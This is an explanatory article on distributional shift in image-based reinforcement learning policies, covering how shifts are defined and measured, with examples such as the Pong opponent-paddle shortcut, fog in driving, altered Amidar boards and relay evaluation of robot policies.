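# Distributional shift in what a reinforcement learning policy sees, and how to measure the damage

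## How a policy learns from images and how it is scored

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for teaching a program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a real road, and after each action it receives a number, the reward, which measures how well that step went. Training adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. The result is a policy, the rule that maps inputs to actions. In many applications the input is an image, either from a game screen or a camera. A policy that plays a game expertly from images may fail at the same game if the background colour changes, which is a well-known weakness of image-based policies. Distributional shift is a difference between the process that generated a policy's experience in training and the process it meets afterwards. The damage from such a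 shift is hard to measure because of how these policies learn and how people score them.

### The loop of interaction

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, built a platform game in which the parts are easy to tell apart. A character runs from left to right along a scrolling course and has to time its jumps. At any moment certain facts hold inside the game, for instance where the character is and what stands in front of it. These facts are the latent state: everything about the environment that determines what happens next and what earns reward, whether or not the policy can see it. In this game the policy cannot. It receives a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels, the observation, which a piece of graphics code, the renderer, draws from the latent state. (On a real robot the camera does the renderer's job.)

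From that picture alone the policy picks one of eight actions, each a combination of three buttons for left, right and jump. Say it picks right and jump together. The game moves the character, works out a reward and arrives at a new latent state. The renderer draws the next picture, and the loop begins again. The reward at each step is

reward = α₁ × new ground − α₂ × jumped − α₃ − α₄ × idle

where "jumped" and "idle" are each 1 or 0 and the α's are fixed weights. New ground means distance beyond the furthest point so far, so running back and forth earns nothing. The α₃ term is a charge for every time step, which makes dawdling expensive.

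An episode is one complete run. In this game it ends when a fixed number of steps has gone by; in others it ends when the player wins or dies. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Often later rewards count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, illustrates how much discounting reduces later rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Because the starting position, the environment or the policy itself may be random, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

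A return is hard to interpret without knowing the reward function. In one group of tests by Cherepanov and colleagues, policies at their best completed the course in about 90% of episodes under training conditions, but their average return was about −118 because penalties outweighed positive rewards. A crude rule that holds down right and jump regardless of the image completed the course in 59% of episodes, with a return of about −5,000.

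Textbooks describe the loop as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the next state and a rule for the reward. The next state depends only on the present state and action. The policy receives the full state in an MDP, but in a partially observed MDP (POMDP) it receives only an observation, which may leave things out. Murphy gives the example of a maze in which the same picture of a door could belong to many places, each of which calls for a different action. Similarly, a single frame of a ball game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The usual remedy is frame stacking, which gives the policy the last few images together.

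### Why a policy has no fixed test set

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard arrangement in supervised learning, in which a model is trained on one set of examples and tested on another set that was held back. The test set is fixed, so if a classifier mislabels one photograph, the next photograph stays the same, and other classifiers are tested on the same photographs.

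No such list exists for a policy, because its test images come into being as it plays. The mathematics makes this plain. The probability of a whole episode is a product with one group of factors for each step:

p(episode) = ρ(s₀) × ∏ₜ O(oₜ|sₜ) × π(aₜ|oₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

Here ρ gives the probability of each starting state, O is the renderer, π is the policy and P is the rules of the game. Because the policy appears at every step, two different policies will produce different collections of images, even if the game and its rendering are identical.

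Suppose that in the platform game one picture leads the policy to jump too late, and the character runs into an obstacle. The next picture shows the character stuck there, a scene that a competent policy may rarely have produced in training, and the policy's next action may well be poor too. Meanwhile, the pictures from further along the course never appear. Testing the policy on images recorded from an expert's run would include some situations it never reaches and miss those its own actions lead to. This is why harm is usually measured differently in supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues note in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) that a shift may lower a supervised model's accuracy, whereas in reinforcement learning it may lower the expected return.

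### Seeds, checkpoints and two learning methods

Chance affects training as well as play. A training seed is the number that starts the random number generator for one training run. It determines the network's initial weights and the random choices made during training, so the same training procedure can produce rather different policies from different seeds. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. An evaluation episode is a run played with learning switched off, only to score the policy.

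Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) followed a typical procedure in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained policies for Atari games from three seeds, and every 500,000 frames they scored the current checkpoint over 32 episodes. They then took the best checkpoint from each run and ran it for five episodes in each of four test environments with new seeds. The resulting score comes from 60 episodes but only three training runs. Cherepanov and colleagues used ten training seeds and 128 evaluation episodes per checkpoint.

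Two learning methods are common in this literature. DQN (deep Q-network, 2015) trains a neural network to estimate the return that would follow each possible action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization, 2017) adjusts the action probabilities directly, raising those of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much a single update can change the policy. Neither method specifies which parts of the image to use, so the policy can learn to rely on anything in the image that helps raise the return during training.

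### Testing a policy where it trained

For years, researchers mostly tested a policy in the same environment they had trained it in. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, called this customary on the most common benchmarks and noted that policies that had mastered ten levels of a video game often failed badly on the eleventh. To measure the problem, they wrote CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level from a number. They trained nine policies, eight on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and one on an unlimited supply, and tested them all on new levels from the same generator. Policies trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on the new levels than on their own, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000.

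An experiment in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) imitated the Atari arrangement more closely. In training, the levels always came in the same order, and a policy moved on to the next level only after completing the current one. Policies became competent at the first several levels in most of the games, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

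These results show that a score from the training environment can overstate how good a policy is, but they do not show why. A new level differs in both layout and appearance, so a policy might fail because it memorised a route, because it relied on some visual detail that is no longer there, or both. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) still describe training and testing in identical environments as typical of traditional benchmarks, and they argue that this masks reliance on shortcuts.

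### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The clearest example of such a shortcut is in Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, which has two paddles and a ball. A player scores a point when the other misses, and the first to 21 wins, so the return lies between −21 and 21 (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026). The computer-controlled opponent follows a fixed rule of keeping its paddle level with the ball. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions every tenth frame, and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The paddle is therefore nearly as good a guide to the ball's height as the ball itself, and may even be more dependable, since the ball flickers on the screen.

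*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes policies trained against two kinds of opponent in a version of Pong written for the experiments. One opponent followed the ball at all times, like the Atari opponent, and the other followed it only when it was coming towards its own side. Policies did better against the constant follower, often reaching the winning 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations. The paper's explanation is that this opponent's paddle gave the policies an additional sign of where the ball was, and it considers policies trained this way unsuitable for playing against people.

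That was still a conjecture based on scores. Delfosse and colleagues could check how a policy made its decisions, because they had trained policies in the form of readable decision trees. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To find out whether ordinary neural-network policies did the same, they made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, the rules or the rewards. PPO policies that had averaged a return of about 16 in the normal game dropped to the level of random play, about −21, and DQN policies suffered similar drops. Importance maps, a common tool for highlighting the parts of an image that matter for a decision, had given no sign of this problem, because they marked the ball as well as both paddles.

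Delfosse and colleagues retrained their tree-based policies with the opponent removed from the input, and these policies played well both in the normal game and in the version with the invisible opponent. Seeing the opponent might help a player aim, but the ball and the policy's own paddle are enough to win. The original policies therefore failed because of what they had learned to rely on, not because the new picture lacked information they needed.

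In a wider study of altered Atari games, Blüml and colleagues left the opponent visible but froze it whenever the ball moved towards the policy's side. This changes the game as well as the image, but it breaks the same link between paddle and ball. Scores fell from 19 to −15 for the DQN policies and from 18 to −15 for the PPO policies. They fell only from 9 to 6 for policies trained with IMPALA, a method for learning on many machines at once, which was used here with a more complex network. Apparently a policy need not depend so heavily on the opponent's paddle, although the IMPALA policies also had the lowest scores before the change.

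Ordinary testing could not have revealed any of this. Suppose one policy follows the ball and another follows the opponent's paddle. In the training environment the two cues agree almost all the time, so both policies press nearly the same buttons and collect nearly the same return. Running more evaluation episodes or adding more seeds does not help, because the cues agree just as often in those episodes. Only images in which the cues disagree can distinguish the two policies, and testers have to create such images deliberately or wait for them to occur naturally.

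Three questions arise for any policy that acts on images, including one that plays Pong. What counts as a shift, given that almost every frame differs from every frame before it? How does a change that arises independently of the policy, such as new lighting or a moved camera, differ from one that someone chooses to do this particular policy the most harm? And which metrics measure the damage, given that a policy's score in Pong cannot fall below −21?

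## What counts as a distributional shift when the input is an image

A useful definition of distributional shift has to concern the process that produces the images, because the images can change when that process does not. The ball in Pong moves in nearly every frame, for example, but nobody would call that a shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists each mechanism that contributes to a single step of interaction and defines a distributional shift as a change in at least one of them.

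### Five places where a shift can start

One step involves a state s, an observation o, an action a, a next state s′ and a reward r. By the chain rule of probability, the joint probability of all five is a product of five factors, each of which may depend on everything earlier in the list. Wibowo and colleagues then drop the observation from the last two factors. For a given state and action, the picture adds nothing about what happens next, since a photograph of a road does not move the cars on it. The reward likewise depends on the events and not on the picture of them. The result is

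p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o|s) × p(a|s, o) × p(s′|s, a) × p(r|s, a, s′)

Here p(o|s) is the renderer, p(a|s, o) is the policy being run, and p(s′|s, a) is the rules of the game. The policy's factor includes s only to keep the formula general; a policy that acts on images receives only o. The factor p(s) can cause shift only at the start of an episode, because every later state results from the previous step.

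Wibowo and colleagues built an example of each kind of shift in a 30-by-30 grid, where a policy receives a small map of the cells around it and has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. After 250 episodes of training, they altered only one of the five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The policy starts on the bottom side | It starts on the right side |
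| Observation | The map shows the surrounding cells in their true places | The map's contents move over by one cell in both directions |
| Policy implementation | The program compares exact action scores | It rounds the scores first |
| Dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell at every step |
| Reward | −0.0001 for a move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the target | −0.1, −1 and +1 |

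Policy implementation is the least familiar of these. After training, developers often round a network's parameters or prune the network so that it runs on a cheaper chip. The same image may then lead to a different action, even though the camera and the road have not changed.

In this scheme, a full description of a shift gives the mechanism that changed and when, as in "someone moved the camera between training and deployment." Reporting that the success rate fell by half is not enough, because any of the five mechanisms could have caused the fall. Wibowo and colleagues treat changes in returns, in success rates and in the states that a policy visits as consequences of a shift, and do not try to infer the cause from them.

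### Neighbouring terms

Two common terms describe when a shift happens, but not its mechanism. In out-of-distribution generalization, the change happens between training and evaluation. In non-stationarity, it happens during an interaction, typically while the policy is still learning. Moving the camera after training creates an out-of-distribution problem, and moving it during training creates non-stationarity, though the renderer changes in the same way both times. Kirk and colleagues limit their survey to zero-shot generalization, a strict form of the after-training case that allows no further training in the test environment and no data from it.

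Objects can move in a stationary environment. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The states and images keep changing, but there is no shift because the rule stays the same. If the obstacles begin to move two cells at a time, or at random, the dynamics have shifted.

New levels from the same generator are a borderline case. Kirk and colleagues distinguish between tests whose new levels come from the training distribution and tests whose new levels come from a different one. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) likewise distinguishes out-of-sample error from out-of-distribution error. On that view, the CoinRun policies failed on new levels because they had learned from too small a sample, not because the distribution had shifted. Wibowo and colleagues don't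 make this distinction and list unseen maze layouts as initial-state shifts. This is partly reasonable, because a policy with 200 training levels only ever starts in one of those 200 during training, but it makes every test on held-out levels a test under shift.

Wibowo and colleagues are stricter about changes that the policy itself causes. As a policy improves, it gets further into a game and sees different images. They do not count this as distributional shift, because the game is the same and only the policy's parameters have changed. For the same reason, they exclude a gap that arises in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings of another policy. Once the new policy acts for itself, it may reach states that the recordings hardly cover. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning routinely call this gap distributional shift, and Wibowo and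 colleagues describe a wider literature that defines the term by differences in the interaction data.

The narrower usage seems preferable here because it separates faults in the environment or camera from faults in what the policy learned. The cases it excludes can still be harmful, since a policy can encounter unfamiliar images even when no mechanism has changed. Wibowo and colleagues say they still want to bring the offline gap, one of these cases, into their framework.

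### A repainted background

Suppose a policy learns the platform game of *KAGE-Bench* against a black background and then plays it against a purple one. The obstacles, physics and rewards stay the same. Which of the five mechanisms has changed?

Cherepanov and colleagues define a visual shift as a change of renderer only, with the dynamics and the rewards fixed. They restrict the latent state to what is relevant for control, and a list of visual settings, such as the background, the lighting and the character's costume, selects the renderer that draws that state. Their software also has settings that would alter the physics or the rewards, so they pair training and test configurations that differ only in their visual settings.

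Wibowo and colleagues count any appearance that is fixed at the start of an episode as part of the initial state. They assign appearance that changes during an episode, such as a video playing in the background or a moving lamp, to the dynamics. Only properties of the camera, such as its position, orientation and field of view, belong to the observation mechanism. When they sorted eleven published studies by this rule, none counted as an observation shift, including one that had tested policies on new background colours. Kirk and colleagues agree with *KAGE-Bench* instead. They treat weather and lighting as changes to the observation function, and they list the versions of the driving simulator CARLA and the robot-arm suite RoboSuite in their survey as varying only the observation. Wibowo and colleagues put CARLA's weather and lighting in the initial state.

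The contextual formalism that Kirk and colleagues use shows why both answers are defensible. Let x be the positions and speeds of everything in the game, and c the background colour, which stays fixed throughout an episode. The renderer is a function φ(x, c).

If the state is the pair (x, c), training episodes always start with c = black and test episodes with c = purple, so the distribution of starting states has changed but φ has not. If the state is x alone, the distribution of starting states is the same, but the renderer has changed from φ(x, black) to φ(x, purple), so a given x now produces a different picture. The images, actions and return are identical under both descriptions, so no experiment could show whether the starting states or the renderer changed. The answer depends entirely on whether the state includes appearance.

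Similar choices arise elsewhere in the factorization. Wibowo and colleagues classify random noise added to a policy's actions during testing as a shift in dynamics, because they define a as the action before the noise. If they had defined a as the action after the noise, the same disturbance would have counted as a change in policy implementation.

We can also keep appearance in the state but mark it as irrelevant. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) splits the state into an endogenous part, which the policy's actions can influence, and an exogenous part, which they cannot influence and which does not affect the endogenous part. In the notation of *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026), each part has its own starting distribution and dynamics. Repainting the background changes the exogenous starting distribution, and playing a video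 in the background changes the exogenous dynamics. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark of simulated bodies with visual distractions, applies the split to the background, the body's colour and the camera's viewpoint. The camera can therefore be part of the state, although Wibowo and colleagues leave it in the observation mechanism.

For policies that act on images, the narrow state is the more convenient choice because we can test any change in appearance simply by asking whether it would alter what happens next or what earns reward. Repainting a distant building would not, but changing the colour of a traffic light would, because driving through a red light has different consequences from driving through a green one. By the same test, in the two Pong experiments, making the opponent's paddle invisible is a visual shift, whereas freezing it is also a shift in dynamics.

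Defining the state narrowly makes observation shift a broad category. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for VRL3, a method for training simulated robot hands. It succeeded about 90% of the time in training and 61% of the time after a mild change of camera view, but never after a change of colours. They classify the camera change as an observation shift and the colour change as an initial-state shift, whereas under the classification in *KAGE-Bench* both are visual shifts. A claim that a policy is "robust to observation shift" therefore means little unless the claimant specifies what changed in the image.

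### A mirrored camera

If a shift is a change in the process, comparing the images before and after may not detect it. Wibowo and colleagues give a small example. A policy can start on the left or the right of some space, and its camera shows which. Before the shift, 70% of episodes start on the left and the camera is accurate. After it, only 30% do, and a mirrored camera shows each side as the other. Both the initial state and the renderer have changed, but 70% of episodes still open with the image "left".

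| True position | Image | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | "left" | 0.7 | 0 |
| Left | "right" | 0 | 0.3 |
| Right | "left" | 0 | 0.7 |
| Right | "right" | 0.3 | 0 |

The two rows that contain the image "left" add up to 0.7 + 0 = 0.7 before and 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 after, so the image appears equally often. Someone who inspected only the starting images, however many, would find no difference. But every combination of position and image that was possible before is now impossible, so the joint distribution has changed as much as a distribution can.

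The policy can fail just as completely. Suppose the reward is in the middle, and in training the policy learned to go right when it saw the image "left" and to go left when it saw "right". If the shift swaps the two images, the policy sees "left" when it is on the right, so it moves further right, away from the reward. When it is on the left, it sees "right" and moves further left, so it fails in every episode.

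The shift stays hidden only until the policy moves. When it goes right, the mirrored camera shows it going left, which never happened in training. A monitor that compared whole sequences of image, action and next image could detect this, while one that compared collections of single images might not. Mirroring the camera alone would also hide the shift if the policy were equally likely to start on either side, because both images would still have probability 0.5.

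Wibowo and colleagues argue that such cancellation can occur only when part of the interaction is hidden. In the full joint distribution, each mechanism generates a different quantity. If some states occur more often than before, changing the renderer cannot restore their frequency, because the renderer only determines how each state looks. They add the condition that the change must affect situations that actually occur. For example, new wallpaper in a room that the policy never enters does not change its experience.

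Comparing images can also falsely indicate a shift, because the images change whenever the policy learns or reaches a new part of a level. So a difference between two collections of images is neither proof of a shift nor necessary for one. On a deployed robot, nobody has a record of the true states, so it may be impossible to tell which mechanism changed. Wibowo and colleagues leave that diagnosis as an open problem.

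### Fog, and information that is no longer there

A purple background and a bank of fog are both visual shifts, but the fog may hide something that the policy needs. Work on block Markov decision processes gives a formal condition for losing no information. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states it as a requirement that two different latent states never generate the same observation. A policy can then, in principle, infer the state from the image and act on it. A purple background meets this condition as long as the character and the obstacles still stand out against it. The trained policy may fail badly, but the best attainable return is unchanged, and a policy trained on purple backgrounds could reach it.

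The condition that different states must produce different images is stricter than it needs to be. Making the opponent invisible in Pong violates it, because two states that differ only in the position of the opponent's paddle then produce the same image. Yet policies retrained without seeing the opponent still played well. The image only needs to contain enough information to choose a good action, and many facts about a state have little bearing on that choice.

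Two renderers can also each preserve everything while no single policy suits both, as with the mirrored camera. A policy trained with either camera could do perfectly, but the image "left" calls for opposite actions under the two, and a policy that reacts only to the current image has no information about which camera took it. Irpan and Song propose that benchmarks should have one policy that is optimal in all the training and test environments, which excludes such cases. New textures in CoinRun meet this requirement because they don't change the best action.

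Irpan and Song's own example of a violation is a simulated robot whose gravity changes without any sign in its inputs. The best action differs between low and high gravity, so a policy that sees only the current positions and speeds of the joints cannot choose correctly in both. Their two remedies are to supply the hidden parameter as an input or to let the policy use its recent history. History would also solve the mirrored camera problem, since the policy could detect the reflection by comparing the images before and after one move.

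No amount of cleverness solves the problem of an obstacle that the fog hides completely. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) sets out the standard way to value a source of information for a single decision. For each possible observation, take the action with the best expected result, and then add up over the observations:

value = Σₒ maxₐ Σₛ u(a, s) × p(o|s) × p(s)

where u(a, s) is the benefit of action a in state s. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead one time in ten. Driving on earns 1 if the road is open and −20 if it is not, and braking earns 0 either way. With a clear view, the best policy drives on when the road is open and brakes when it is not, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. In a fog so dense that both situations produce the same grey picture, the policy has to choose one action for both. Driving on is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 and braking is worth 0, so the best attainable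 value is 0.

If a policy trained in clear weather responds to the grey picture as it would to an open road, its average falls from 0.9 to −1.1, a loss of 2.0. No policy could have avoided 0.9 of this loss, because the information was gone, but this one could have avoided the other 1.1 by braking. In thinner fog that hides a fraction h of the obstacles, driving on whenever the road looks empty is worth 0.9 − 2h. That is 0.5 when the fog hides one obstacle in five, but it drops below zero once the fog hides more than 45% of them, and braking becomes the better response to a road that looks empty.

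That lost information cannot help is a general theorem. A garbled observation is one that has passed through some further random scrambling with no access to the true state, and garbling can never raise the value of a decision problem. Krishnamurthy (2018), in *New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a POMDP*, gives a version for sequences of decisions, in which the best attainable discounted return with the noisier sensor is no higher than with the better one. His theorem covers problems in which the actions select a sensor and do not affect the thing it measures, which leaves out driving. But a simple argument covers driving too: a policy with the clear image could always scramble the image itself and then do whatever the best policy for scrambled images does, so it can do at least as well. (Real fog fits the definition imperfectly. Distant objects fade more than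 near ones, so the haze itself carries some information about distance.)

Whether fog removes information the policy needs also depends on the situation. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added artificial fog to recorded drives and used them to test Alpamayo R1, a driving model that outputs a planned path and a written explanation of it. Their light haze corresponds to a visibility of about 500 metres and their dense fog to about 100. In the dense fog, a car 20 metres ahead is still visible, though with less contrast, but a car 150 metres ahead is not. The distant car hardly matters yet at low speed, but it may on a motorway. They worry that a model will lose track of the vehicle ahead and infer that the road is clear.

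Priyadershi and Frtunikj measure error as the average distance between the planned path and the one the car actually drove. Dense fog raised this error from 2.00 to 2.09 metres. But the fog was not there during the drive, so a plan that slowed down for it would fall behind the recorded car and count as worse. They acknowledge that some of the error added by image noise could reflect appropriate caution, although they consider the largest changes of plan too erratic for that.

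*Pictura* (2026) compares a driving policy trained on camera views with one that receives the positions of everything in the scene. When the testers moved a pedestrian along a path behind a vehicle, the policy with full access kept reacting after the pedestrian was out of view. The camera-trained policy could not, but driving tests showed that it had learned to be careful where its view ended. Blocked views were a normal part of its training, so a hidden pedestrian is not a distributional shift here. However, the behaviour of a policy with full information is the wrong standard for a camera-trained policy, which cannot see the hidden pedestrian.

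This also affects how to read *KAGE-Bench*. Cherepanov and colleagues hold the dynamics and rewards fixed, so the game itself is no harder, but it may still be harder to play from the new images. One of their tests adds seven figures with the same shape and colour as the character, and the policy receives a single frame with no history. That frame may not show which of the eight figures the policy controls, in which case even a policy trained under those conditions would sometimes have to guess.

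## When an observation is unseen

A policy that works from detailed images hardly ever sees the same one twice. Its failures are often blamed on unseen images, but taken literally, this explains very little. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games in which a program generates the levels. A Procgen image has only 64 by 64 pixels, but with three colour values per pixel that makes 12,288 numbers, and changing any of them by one unit makes a new image. Sensor noise in a real camera constantly causes such changes, so a robot facing a blank wall receives a stream of unseen images without being harmed by them.

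Whether an observation is unseen depends on how we compare it with those from training. If we compare exact pixels, nearly every observation is new. Perceptual distance, which measures how different two images look, treats similar-looking pictures of a wall as the same. We could instead ignore the image and ask whether the policy has been in this latent state before. A repainted background would then not be new, although it may change most of the pixels. Or we could ask whether training ever sampled this level, room or weather. These standards often disagree, so the choice matters, and automatic novelty detectors depend on it too.

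### Where a policy goes, and where it could never go

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose the latent state. There are far more possible images than situations in a game, and nobody should expect a policy to cope with random pixels. They sorted the latent states of a game by how a trained policy π, playing from the normal start, relates to them:

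- On-policy states are those that π itself reaches with more than some tiny probability.
- Off-policy states are those that π does not reach but some other policy would.
- Unreachable states are valid under the rules of the game, but no policy gets to them from the normal start.

Good performance in on-policy states is called repetition, in off-policy states interpolation, and in unreachable states extrapolation. For repetition, two conditions must hold in every on-policy state s:

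|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ  and  v*(s) − v_π(s) < β

Here v_π(s) is the average return the policy collects from s onwards, v̂(s) is its network's forecast of that return, v*(s) is the best return any policy could collect from s, and δ and β are small tolerances. The forecast has to be roughly right and the policy's play nearly optimal. Interpolation and extrapolation require the same for every first action in the states they cover, not just the one the policy would choose.

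Testing a policy in its training environment measures only repetition, the weakest of the three. Witty and colleagues use a small grid to argue that even interpolation is not enough to show generalization. The player starts from a fixed cell and has to move one column to the right at every step, so it can never visit the cells directly above its start. With enough exploration, a program that stores a value for each cell and action in a table could learn the values for every reachable cell. It would then pass the tests for repetition and interpolation, but it would have no learned values for a cell it had not visited.

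The argument is weaker for a game with so many reachable states that no training run could visit them all. But an unreachable state is certain to be new, which helps an outside tester who has no training records and so can't tell which off-policy states the policy has already seen.

### One filled line in Amidar

Amidar is an Atari game that resembles Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and earns reward the first time it covers each line segment, and the episode ends when one of five enemies touches the player. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version so that they could edit the latent state, and they trained a DQN policy that takes the four most recent greyscale frames as input. Every training game began from the same position. They then started a game from that position with one line segment already filled in, which could never have happened in training. The policy's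 total reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change had, if anything, put the player closer to finishing the level.

The altered board is hardly new by perceptual distance. The change is a shift in the initial state under the scheme of Wibowo and colleagues. It is not a visual shift, because a filled segment no longer earns reward.

Witty and colleagues produced off-policy states by having the policy under test take control partway through a game. Four people played 30 games each, and the policy took over a selection of these games between 100 and 900 steps in. In other tests, a differently trained policy played the opening, or the policy under test played its own opening and then made 10 or 20 random moves. Random moves are easy to generate, but they can end the episode early or leave the player somewhere it would have gone anyway.

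A low score from an unusual start is ambiguous because the start itself may be bad. If an enemy is about to catch the player, even perfect play earns little. Witty and colleagues did not know the best possible score on each kind of altered board, so they trained a benchmark policy on each kind to estimate it.

| Change before play begins | Benchmark policy's score, as a share of the ordinary policy's normal score |
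|---|---|
| One extra line segment | 94% |
| One enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |
| One to four line segments already filled | 77% |
| Player starts at a random position | 90% |

Filling four of the 88 segments removes less than 5% of them, and the benchmark policy for such boards still reached 77% of the normal score. Difficulty therefore cannot explain why the original policy mostly stood still on these boards and when it started from random positions, often ending the episode without covering a single segment. The condition with fewer enemies is harder to interpret. Removing enemies ought to make the game easier, so the benchmark's 14% may reflect training that went badly, and a low score from the original policy is weak evidence there.

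The network's forecasts did not reveal the problem. In the normal game they were sometimes slightly too high and sometimes slightly too low, but in off-policy and unreachable states they were always too high. The best remedy was to vary the training by starting every episode with 50 random actions, which almost doubled total reward from the human starts and on all the altered boards.

That was a single game and a single family of learning methods. Blüml and colleagues have since tested several methods on 17 Atari games, mostly with changes that make the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the cars stand still. In Space Invaders, the shields move one or three pixels to the right. They checked the difficulty with people instead of benchmark policies. More than 120 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered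 version for 15. Human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the pixel-based method least affected by the changes, lost more than half its score in 10 of them.

The comparison slightly favors people because they could keep learning while they played the altered version, and the policies could not. It also mixes different kinds of change. Moving the shields creates an unreachable state as Witty and colleagues define it, but stopping the cars changes the rules of the game, which their definitions hold fixed. Even so, a policy that can cross a road full of moving cars but fails when the cars are stopped has learned something other than how to avoid cars.

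### Taking over from a stranger

The altered boards in Amidar could not arise in ordinary play. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, found that policies also fail in situations that another policy reaches while performing well. They trained 160 policies to control simulated robots, ten for each combination of four robots and four learning methods. In relay evaluation, one policy (the stranger) controls the robot first, and the policy under test takes over partway through the run.

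Testing a policy from a state where the robot is already toppling would be unfair, so Lan and colleagues recorded 200 runs from each stranger, kept the 100 with the highest returns, and sampled five handover states from each of those runs. The stranger had gone on to do well from each of these states, so recovery was possible. The tested policy failed if the simulator ended the episode early, for example because the robot had fallen over.

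The table gives failure rates for PPO and for SAC (soft actor-critic), a method that encourages varied actions during training. For each method, the strangers are policies trained by that same method with different random seeds.

| Robot | PPO, own runs | PPO, strangers' runs | SAC, own runs | SAC, strangers' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
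| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The Humanoid has the most complicated body to balance, whereas the Ant has four legs and is hard to topple. Lan and colleagues saw that each Humanoid policy kept its balance by holding the upper body in a different posture. A policy that takes over from another has to move the robot from that policy's posture to its own without falling, and it has had little practice at this. On a two-dimensional map of the states that six Humanoid policies visited, each policy's states hardly overlapped with the others'. Humanoid policies trained against perturbed inputs still failed on 77% of the states from other such policies.

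All of these policies took state vectors (lists of numbers such as joint angles and speeds) as input rather than images, so the results are not evidence about cameras or renderers. They do show how little an ordinary test covers. Such a test starts every episode close to one fixed position, so a competent policy stays within the narrow set of states it has practised, and the 3.9% applies only to those states. A policy that works from images has the same problem, in addition to any problems with the images themselves.

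*Bad Habits* (2023) proposes policy confounding as a cause. A policy influences what it observes, so it can create correlations that hold only while it keeps behaving the same way. Suppose a delivery robot always drives on the left side of the corridor when its next stop is on the left. It may learn to turn according to its position in the corridor instead of the address, and then turn the wrong way after someone pushes it to the other side. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this failure from a failure to adapt to new rewards, observations or dynamics, because the environment is the same. It cites relay evaluation as evidence of the failure. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) also evaluates robustness from a separate set of starting states, on the grounds that a policy can perform well from the usual ones without performing well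 from others.

### New levels, new values and new combinations

The more common approach is to hold out whole environments. Kirk and colleagues describe it with a contextual MDP, in which the environment draws a context c for each episode. In the repainted platform game c was the background colour, but it can also be a level number or a camera angle. If R(π, C) is the average return of policy π over a set of contexts C, the generalization gap is

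gap = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

How to interpret a gap depends on how the training and test values relate. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) varies physical quantities such as the length of a pendulum or the mass of a robot's torso. Test values within the training range measure interpolation, and values outside it measure extrapolation. Witty and colleagues define the same terms by the states that other policies could reach, not by the range of a setting.

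When two settings vary, a test can combine familiar values in a pair that training never included. Suppose a robot trains with its camera tilted by 0 to 10 degrees and its lamp at 40% to 80% of full power. A test at 5 degrees and 60% is interpolation, and one at 20 degrees and 60% is extrapolation in the tilt alone. But if the lamp was always bright in training when the camera was level and dim when it was tilted, then a test with a level camera and a dim lamp is what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. Checking each setting separately would reveal nothing unusual, but the joint distribution has shifted, and the policy had little chance to learn that tilt and brightness can vary independently.

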